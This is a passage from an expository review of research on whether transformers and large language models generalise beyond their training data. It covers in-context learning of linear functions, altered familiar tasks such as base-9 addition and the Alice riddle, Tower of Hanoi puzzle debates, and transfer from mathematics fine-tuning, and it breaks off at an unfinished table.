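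Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only part of what full transformers do. In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that when the outputs follow a curve, the simplified version, linear attention, learns only the linear part and the rest acts as noise. Adding ordinary network layers before the attention helps, and von Oswald and colleagues used them to learn sine waves from examples. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that one fixed, large enough transformer can learn any function in a broad class from a few examples, though the proof, like Cybenko's theorem, doesn't cover training.

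### Ruling out memorised answers

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a standard transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear functions of 20 inputs. Each function multiplies every input by its own coefficient and adds the results. They drew new coefficients at random for every training prompt, and the model had to predict each output from the examples before it.

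Twenty examples without noise are enough to determine the 20 unknown coefficients, so least squares, the textbook method, then makes no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

The model was not matching each prompt to the nearest function in a stored list from its training. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the closest of the 32 million training functions would leave an average error of about 0.2. They also trained a model on only 10,000 functions. The closest match would then leave an error of 0.5, yet this model did about as well as the original.

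Other models in the same study learned decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. After 100 examples of an unfamiliar tree, the transformer's error was 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used program for learning trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when the researchers gave it only the sign of each input (positive or negative), which is all these trees depend on. The transformer had the advantage of having trained on a huge number of trees from the same source.

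The limits resemble those of the worked example. The linear model had learned a procedure that worked well with larger coefficients but poorly with larger inputs. When Garg and colleagues tripled the coefficients, the model's error after 40 examples rose to only 0.028. When they tripled the inputs, it rose to 0.58.

It is debatable whether each new function counts as a new task. The coefficients are new, but they come from the same distribution as those in training. A defender of premise 2 can say that fitting a linear function is the one task the model has learned and that every prompt is a new example of it. A tougher test would train the model on a limited set of functions and test it on others.

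### How many training tasks it takes

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on fixed sets of linear functions of eight inputs. They used sets of different sizes and tested the models on linear functions drawn from the whole range. Each prompt held up to 16 examples, with some random noise in the outputs.

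The researchers compared the models with two ideal predictors. The first, a mathematically exact version of Chollet's retrieval, treats the training functions as the only possible ones and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples in the prompt. The second is ridge regression, which fits a function directly to the examples with a mild preference for small coefficients. Suppose the training functions had slopes of 1 and 3 and the prompt's examples followed a slope of 10. The first predictor would predict a slope of about 3, while the second, given enough examples, would predict nearly 10.

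With up to about 64 training functions, the transformers behaved like the first predictor, doing very well on the training functions and badly on new ones. With more functions, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below it, extra training on the same functions eventually pushed the model towards retrieval. Above it, extra training brought the model closer to ridge regression, so it got better at new functions.

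The result above the threshold is odd because the first predictor has a lower error on the training functions. Training rewards the model for behaving like that predictor, yet the model ends up with the more general procedure. A perfectly fitted function would have been narrower than the one training produced.

The training functions didn't have to cover the space densely either. When the researchers increased the number of inputs from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, while the space of possible functions grew exponentially. Chollet and Watson's conclusion from pictures of digits, that generalisation needs dense coverage, therefore doesn't apply to these tasks.

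A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions. Raventós and colleagues suggest that capacity raises the threshold up to a point. If that is right, a larger model may need more varied training before it stops relying on what it has memorised.

The length of training can also determine which solution a model uses. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) gives a theory of this for models that predict the next symbol in a sequence. Its example has 512 training topics, each with its own fixed probabilities for 32 symbols. A model with no information about the topics can estimate a symbol's probability by counting how often it has appeared in the prompt, adding one, and dividing by the length so far plus 32. If three of the first eight symbols are A, its estimate for A is 4/40, or 10%. The theory predicts that this general method is available early in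 training, and that a specialised method, which uses information about the 512 topics, appears only when the number of training symbols exceeds the number of parameters in the process that generates them. Trained transformers closely matched these predictions. More training can therefore make a model narrower if nobody adds new topics.

One mechanism may be able to both retrieve and learn, although these studies treat the two as distinct solutions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examined a component that recognises which training task a prompt comes from. The component sometimes handled new tasks too, depending on how many tasks the training included and how much information it could represent.

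### Tasks outside the training range

Raventós and colleagues trained their models on functions spread in every direction across the task space, so a new function could fall among those used in training. Two other studies left out whole regions of that space, or whole types of function, and got very different results.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on straight lines and sinusoids, which are smooth, repeating waves. When the examples in the prompt came from a line or a wave, the model continued that line or wave. They then gave it examples from a weighted sum of the two, such as a wave rising along a slope. The model approximated the sum with the line or the wave if one clearly dominated, but its predictions were erratic if both contributed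 substantially.

Chollet would predict this failure. The model could fit a line or a wave but not their sum, although a sum is a very simple combination. The task was new, but the domain, curves with one input, was familiar. In effect, the model had learned to choose one of two families and fit a function within it, and none of its training prompts required it to add a line to a wave.

Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested waves that repeated much faster or slower than usual. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion training sequences would have had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled uncommon frequencies but failed as they became so rare that training hardly covered them.

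Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, got the opposite result with a different kind of gap. They used linear functions of ten inputs. The ten coefficients of each function define an arrow, and if all the arrows have the same length, their tips lie on a sphere. They picked one arrow as the pole and trained each model only on functions whose arrows were within a certain angle of it, called the half-angle. The tips of these arrows form a cap on the sphere, like the area around the North Pole down to some latitude. The researchers then tested the models on functions with arrows from all over the sphere, including near the opposite pole.

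When the half-angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere. Adding noise to the outputs moved the change to about 135 degrees. Similar changes occurred when the models had to sort inputs into two classes or learn a small nonlinear network from examples.

The best possible predictor for the training tasks, called Bayes-optimal, can't do this. It combines the evidence in the prompt with exact knowledge of which functions occur in training. No function outside the cap occurs there, so it rules them all out. If the true arrow is at the opposite pole and the cap has a half-angle of 120 degrees, the closest arrow it can choose is 60 degrees off, however many examples it gets. The transformers beat it outside the cap because they hadn't learned that training functions came only from the cap.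 As in the work of Raventós and colleagues, the model was more general because it fell short of the best fit to the training tasks.

It is easy to read too much into the figure of 120 degrees. A cap of that size covers three quarters of an ordinary sphere and about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions, so training left out only a small part of the task space. But the models still solved tasks near the opposite pole, which were far from every training task. The change also came at about 120 degrees in three dimensions, where training left out a quarter of the sphere.

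### Why the results differ

One reason is the variety of the training tasks, which depends on at least the width of the cap and the number of functions. Goddard and colleagues varied both, training 480 models with different caps and between 4 and 2,048 functions. A model worked outside the cap only if it was trained with both a wide cap and enough functions. With few functions, some models failed on new functions even inside the cap. Thousands of very similar tasks may therefore teach a model less than one would expect from their number.

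The other reason is that the experiments changed different things between training and testing. In the experiment with the cap, the inputs stayed the same and only the coefficients changed, so fitting a linear function was still the right procedure. Yadlowsky and colleagues changed the relationship between examples and answers, so that neither of the model's two procedures gave the right answer. Goddard and colleagues report that other researchers found that transformers fail when the inputs shift, but they suspect that those models had trained on too narrow a range of inputs.

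Goddard and colleagues also discuss a study in which transformers failed when the test functions were at right angles to the training functions. For example, a model might be trained only on functions that depend on the first five of ten inputs, then tested on functions that depend on the last five. Nothing in training would show it that the last five inputs can matter. Marcus's even numbers posed the same problem, because their last binary digit was always 0. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) similarly restricted the training tasks to a limited set of directions, and its one-layer model did worse than random guessing on tasks outside them. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) also explains generalization mainly by how well the training and test tasks match.

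A model can still produce something absent from its training data if the prompt supplies enough information about it. In *Transformers as In-Context Samplers* (2026), a transformer received points sampled from a shape and generated more points from the same shape. Its training data contained the outline and eyes of a face but no mouth. When the prompt contained points from a smiling mouth, the model generated more points of the mouth. It had apparently learned to work from the sample in the prompt instead of always drawing the parts it had trained on.

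### Combining known steps

Yadlowsky and colleagues' model failed to combine two types of function. Many real tasks instead require combining familiar steps in a new order. Since 2024, leading LLMs have done much of their work by writing out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small models on strings of letters and two operations, rotation and shifting. Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to carry out two operations in a row and to write down the string the first one produced.

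When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training, the models got 100% completely right. When it used a new pair made of familiar operations, they got 0.01%. The researchers scored the written steps and the final answers separately:

| Pairs of operations in training | Pair in the test | Written steps correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
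| rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models wrote correct steps and then gave a wrong answer. In the last two, they wrote the steps in the order they had trained on, but their answers were correct because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. A reader who checked only the answers would have credited the models with a skill they lacked.

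Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They found that models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to get back to four.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. In the first row of the table, the second operation again never varied when it mattered, because every training example that began with a shift continued with a rotation. A model could therefore learn "after a shift, rotate" and ignore the name of the second operation without making any training mistakes. The second row has the same problem with the operations swapped. Three pairs are also very few compared with the thousands of functions that Raventós and colleagues' models needed.

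Zhao and colleagues also report that the models scored 0% when the test involved an operation missing from training. No learner could do better unless the prompt explained the operation, so this result isn't evidence of a weakness specific to transformers. The models quickly picked up the missing kind of task with further training in which only about 1.5 in 10,000 examples showed it. They do depend on their training data, but a developer who knows what is missing can easily fix the gap.

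In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a reply to Zhao and colleagues, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects that a model with around 600,000 weights is too small to reason, and that following a fixed sequence of operations is computation rather than reasoning. He argues that reasoning involves choosing between options and turning back after a mistake, which LLMs do in ordinary language. He also complains that Zhao and colleagues never compare their models with people, who also reason badly outside their own fields.

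Goedecke's point about size is somewhat weaker now. Zhao and colleagues' revised paper includes models with up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch, and they found similar trends after further training two existing LLMs with 8 and 14 billion weights. The comparison with people doesn't help much here either, since anyone who had understood both operations could shift a word twice. Goedecke is right, however, that the task leaves no room for trying something, noticing that it fails and trying something else, so the experiment can't show how well models do that.

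Other experiments on combining steps have had better results. The models in *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) generalised on problems that combine several steps, provided their training data included written chains of thought. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) attributes such generalisation to variety in the training data, as the studies of linear functions did. But variety had a limited effect in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which trained models to write small programs and measured how far each test program was from the training set. Sampling the training programs more diversely raised the success rate outside the training distribution from about 10% to about 19%.

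*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to two properties of the tests: whether a new sequence of operations is equivalent to one from training, as rotate–shift is to shift–rotate, and how well the training data cover the individual operations. The paper suggests that many reported successes of models trained only on final answers may come from the design of the test. The 100% final-answer scores in Zhao and colleagues' table are a good example.

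There is also a theoretical reason to expect that a model can complete tasks outside its training by combining steps it has learned. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) starts from the view that a model uses the examples in its prompt to identify one of its training tasks. Under that view, the model can never identify a task absent from training, but it can still complete one if somebody splits it into steps that training covered, such as extracting a field from a record, converting it and checking the result. Errors accumulate from step to step, so a single unreliable step can ruin a long plan. If each of 50 steps independently had a 1% chance of going wrong, the whole plan would succeed about 60% of the time.

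Tong and colleagues assume the plan is given, so Roitblat's objection about human help applies here too. But dividing a job into steps may itself be a familiar kind of task for an LLM whose training data contain many plans.

### What small models can't settle about large ones

Goddard and colleagues' results refute premise 2 as a claim about all fitted functions, this time for new tasks as well as new examples. Yadlowsky and colleagues' results refute the claim that all transformers generalise in this way.

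It is harder to say which of these cases an LLM resembles. The small models trained only on neatly arranged examples, whereas ordinary text contains few passages in that form. One can count the linear functions used as training tasks and measure the angles between them, but nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks or what the equivalent of 120 degrees would be. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, though they think a fairly modest threshold may allow LLMs to solve many tasks quite unlike their training text. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version of their model that handled numbers as separate symbols, more like the way LLMs handle words, but couldn't get its error to fall significantly.

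Large models also go through stages of training that most of these experiments leave out. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) points out that controlled studies of combining steps don't directly address the later stage in which developers reward a language model for good answers. That stage could teach the model to check its work and change course, or it could make the model more specialised.

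Nearly all of these tests also stay within one domain. A model trained on linear functions is tested on more linear functions, or perhaps on a different curve. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) cites several studies in which transformers trained on large volumes of synthetic tasks worked well on real-world tasks without retraining. These results are more encouraging for transfer, though a real series of measurements may still have much in common with a synthetic one.

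Experimenters usually can't find out exactly how far a prompt is from an LLM's training data. The closest they can come is to take a task the training data almost certainly covered, such as ordinary arithmetic, and change one of its rules.

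## Large language models on altered versions of familiar tasks

Anyone who understands a familiar task should do about as well when a detail of it changes. If a model's score falls sharply after such a change, the model probably learned the usual version of the task rather than the general method for doing it.

### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tried this on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, by asking it to add two-digit numbers in base 9. In ordinary base 10, the digits of a number stand for ones, tens and hundreds. In base 9 they stand for ones, nines and eighty-ones, and there is no digit 9. The sum 27 + 62 then goes like this:

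- Ones: 7 + 2 makes nine, which base 9 writes as 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
- Nines: 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1 again.
- Eighty-ones: write the carried 1.

In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. The two numbers are 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 6 × 9 + 2 = 56 in base 10, and they add up to 81, which is written as 100 in base 9. Anyone who recalled the familiar base-10 sum would answer 89, which isn't a number in base 9. The method is the same in both bases, except that one carries at nine instead of ten.

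Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work step by step, first without solved examples and then with 16 in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Base | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 mostly interpreted the instruction correctly. When asked which number comes next in base 9, it was right 90% of the time. It also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. How often a base appears in text seems to have mattered more than how close it is to base 10.

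The scores in the right-hand column are harder to explain as memorised answers. Sixteen examples in the prompt more than doubled the base-9 score without changing the model's weights. Chollet could say that the examples helped the model find a program for base 9 that it had already stored, but then the lower score measured how well the prompt retrieved that program.

The drop varied widely among the study's 11 kinds of task. GPT-4 was 87.8% accurate at judging whether a four-move chess opening was legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it could say where the pieces now stood. In a version of the programming language Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, its success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5% on problems where the difference matters. Its accuracy in logic fell less, from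 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

### Rare ciphers and unlikely sentences

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted such failures from how LLMs are trained. A system trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better when the task is common or the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even where a fixed rule determines the answer.

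One of their tests used ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13, which Zhao and colleagues also used, is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, but produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" when the shift was 12.

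GPT-4 had similar trouble with altered formulas. It correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

McCoy and colleagues also kept the task the same and varied only how likely the answer was. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were likely sequences of words, but only 13% of unlikely ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. These were new examples of a known task, which even Chollet expects models to handle. The results therefore give Premise 2 some support, though accuracy declined as answers became less likely, with no sharp cutoff.

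GPT-4 is now several generations old, so neither study describes a current model. McCoy and colleagues also left out the training that comes after next-word prediction, in which developers now reward successful chains of reasoning.

### School maths and the Alice riddle

GSM8K is a popular set of school maths problems whose answers may have leaked into training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with two extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant clause that should not affect the difficulty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Google's Gemma 2 9B, and three larger ones from OpenAI.

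| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the numbers made little difference to the OpenAI models' scores, and o1-mini's improved. The smaller drops may be due to chance. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly in the long run will score below 87 or above 93 on roughly a quarter of 100-question tests. Critics argued for a different statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under its assumptions. The difficulty with extra conditions had also largely disappeared by the end of 2024, since o1-preview handled them about as well as the original problems.

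Adding an irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models match problems to patterns in their training data, where a number in a word problem is nearly always needed to solve it. This explains the kiwi mistake well, but schoolchildren learn the same convention. Some of the other added clauses are also less clearly irrelevant than the one about small kiwis. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably leave out the donated items.

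*Alice in Wonderland* (2024), by Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, tests language models with a straightforward riddle: "Alice has four brothers and one sister. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is two, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4 was nearly always right with these numbers, but nearly always wrong when Alice had one brother and four sisters, which makes the answer five. Over four versions of the riddle, the newer GPT-4o averaged 65% correct and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most other models stayed below 20%.

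Nezhurina and colleagues also described the same family but asked how many girls it contained, which has the same answer as the riddle. Even models that never solved the riddle were nearly always right, so they could evidently count Alice as a girl and add her to her sisters. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" to the riddle raised scores, although the word "she" had already made that clear. The scores of two reasoning models, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still varied widely on other versions of the riddle.

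If a model always applied the rule "Alice's sisters plus one", its accuracy would not swing from nearly 100% to nearly zero when only the numbers changed. Still, the correct answers usually came with correct reasoning, and Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is fragile, not that it is absent.

### Retrieval or partial skill

If the models had only retrieved stored answers to the usual versions, they should have failed almost completely on the altered ones, but GPT-4 scored 38.6% in base 9, far too high for guessing. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the altered one, which suggests that both versions require some of the same skill. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist to varying degrees. Chollet's stored programs could produce the same mixture if some of them also work on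 cases slightly different from the ones they came from.

People are also better at familiar versions of a task. Most adults would be slower at adding in base 9 than in base 10, and psychologists have long known that people judge a logical argument less accurately when its conclusion contradicts what they believe. Drops like GPT-4's in logic therefore also occur in people. Wu and colleagues suspect that people do worse on unfamiliar versions only when they are short of time, and would do equally well if they could check their work. Testing this hypothesis would require giving people and models the same altered tasks and generous time.

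One comparison with people does point to memorisation. The AIME is an American mathematics competition with new questions every year. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noted in *The Illusion of Thinking* that human competitors did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while the models they tested did worse. This suggests that the 2025 questions were probably no harder, and that the models may have done better on the 2024 questions because those were in their training data.

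### Puzzles that get longer

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used puzzles whose difficulty they could control. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rules stay the same as disks are added, but solving the puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

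"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles of increasing size, without letting them run code. Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

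Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seldom seen them in training. If so, Premise 2 predicts the difference in performance. But River Crossing also offers more choices at each step, while the next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, so the difference could have another cause.

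Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objected that the experiment was at fault because some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat for *k* people is enough only if *k* is at least 4 or there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, yet the original test included puzzles with six or more and counted the models' answers to these as failures.

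Lawsen also argued that long answers run into output limits. At about 10 tokens (words or word fragments) per move, a solution for 12 disks needs about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 needs about 82,000, which is above the limit of 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that solves 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small.

Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river-crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. Models already failed at river crossings with three pairs of actors and agents. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, yet the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen had conceded that most models failed well before the token limit, but replied that the models cut long answers short by choice.

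*Lost in Context* (2026) tested newer models on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks and attributed some failures to "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up early as if space were running out. The share of failures it attributed to this varied by model. It was 73.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% for DeepSeek-R1, both of which Shojaee and colleagues had tested. For the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was only 10.7%, so most of that model's failures need another explanation.

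### Small errors and code

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors build up. They gave three models a tower of ten disks and a simple rule for finding each move. They shuffled the disks' labels, which made a memorised solution useless. Accuracy still fell sharply as the number of moves grew.

In their account, a transformer's attention always takes in a little irrelevant information. The resulting errors accumulate with the length of the task, and the model makes a mistake when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula uses the length *c*, a noise rate *r*, and the number of directions in which errors can push the answer. If there are two such directions, it simplifies to

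accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. On a graph, this drop looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning, even though the noise rate is constant.

Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted most of their results on eight tasks, from reversing lists to multiplication. It failed completely for ordinary addition by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they told the model to use one method, the formula fitted. If they are right, failures on long puzzles support Chollet's complaint that neural networks are inexact, but not his claim that the models lack a method. Most people would also make a mistake if they wrote out 1,023 moves.

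*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) presents a harder successor to these puzzles. The model must discover a hidden rule made of many clauses. Each clause has three inputs and is true if all three are 1. A switch turns each clause on or off. The output is 1 if an odd number of the switched-on clauses are true, and 0 otherwise.

The model receives the clauses discovered so far and 32 examples in which the next clause is switched on. If an odd number of the known clauses are true in an example but the output is 0, the next clause must also be true, so its three inputs are all 1. The model can combine such clues to work out which three of the 12 inputs belong to the clause. A random guess would be right one time in 220. The researchers generate the rules at random, so it is very unlikely that any of them appeared in a model's training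 data.

Koplow and colleagues tested two frontier models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to run code. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts.

| Known clauses | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

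At least on this test, the collapse persists in 2026 for models working alone but almost disappears when they can run programs. Running the code is essential. When Koplow and colleagues tested two smaller models that could still see a working program but could no longer run it, accuracy on the next clause dropped to about the level of guessing.

Shojaee and colleagues had not let models use tools, because programs that solve their puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could succeed without understanding anything. They accepted that allowing tools is fairer when nobody has already written the program. Koplow and colleagues' task comes closer to meeting that condition, although its parts, such as counting true clauses and checking 220 combinations, are routine programming. As with Frieder's game-playing system, the fitted function's performance on its own is a poor guide to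 what the whole system can do.

### Orbits without Newton's law

A model may also predict its data very well without learning the law that produced them. The model in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) predicted the orbits of planets but did not recover Newton's law of gravitation.

The researchers tested what the model had learned with an "inductive bias probe". Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favor some functions over others when several fit the data. The probe repeatedly fits the model to small artificial datasets that obey a known law, then compares the functions the model learns with those the law allows. If training on orbits had taught the model Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn a function that obeys the law, but the functions it learned did not obey it.

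The model handled new orbits but failed at a new task in the same domain. This is good evidence for premise 2 in one model, and a reason not to infer an understanding of physics from accurate predictions. It is weaker evidence about LLMs, because their training text states Newton's law many times. Ancient astronomers also lacked the right law, but they forecast the positions of planets for centuries using combinations of circles.

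### What the training data may have contained

Wu and colleagues chose variants less common than the usual task, but could not guarantee that any was absent from the training data. Base 9 appears in textbooks, and people play the chess variant. Performance might have dropped more on entirely new tasks.

The drop can also exaggerate a model's dependence on its training data, because the altered task may be harder. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10. Wu and colleagues also asked models for notes from well-known tunes in unfamiliar keys. A musician might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one.

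New models' scores on these old tests are also harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues published their data, and Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates, so later developers may have trained models on them, deliberately or not. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that better scores on older tests may come from repeated exposure over several generations of models. A current model that gets the kiwi problem right may have learned to ignore irrelevant facts in general, or only to recognise this kind of trick question.

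Randomly generated tests, such as those of Koplow and colleagues, prevent a model from memorising individual answers. But a developer could generate millions of similar rules and train a model on them, and every later test would be a new example of a task the model had been trained on.

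## Training in one domain, testing in another

Adding in base 9 and solving a riddle with different numbers only test transfer within a domain. Premise 2 also has a stronger form, which rules out transfer from one domain to another.

Game-playing programs show this most clearly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and learned them by playing against itself, starting with random moves. In chess, it overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training and later played it 100 times without losing. The researchers used the same algorithm and network design for all three games but trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that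 a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The learning procedure was general, but the researchers had to run it again for each game, which Chollet says happens when a system has skill without general intelligence.

However, these networks had little chance to transfer what they learned. A network that can only output places to put a stone cannot output a bishop's move. An LLM uses text for every task, so the same weights handle chess and contract law, and training on one can help or harm the other.

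A domain that is new to an LLM may be absent only from fine-tuning (the later training on a smaller set of examples), or also from pretraining (the initial training on text). Transfer is much easier to demonstrate when the domain was included in pretraining.

### Training on mathematics alone

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. They compared two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy worked solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

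| Test | Before | After copying solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods taught the model mathematics, but copying made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 20 published models, and they suggest that copying disturbs more of what the model already knew. Copying changed the model's internal representations and word choice more than reinforcement learning did, even on questions unrelated to mathematics.

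The transfer index divides the relative gain on other tests by the relative gain in mathematics. If programming rose from 40 to 50 (a gain of 25%) while mathematics rose from 40 to 60 (50%), the index would be 50%. This measure gives too much weight to tests on which the model started badly. In the study, the planning score rose by 511% and the programming score by 37%, so an average of the two would mostly reflect planning, and the individual scores are a better guide.

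*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also reports that transfer occurred with reinforcement learning but not with imitation, although its supposedly out-of-domain tests were still mathematical.

### What pretraining had already supplied

Transfer varies a lot with the domain. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. Their logic problems concerned knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she must be a knave, because a knight couldn't truthfully say that. Her statement is therefore false, so Bob is a knight. The table shows how many percentage points the model gained on each test.

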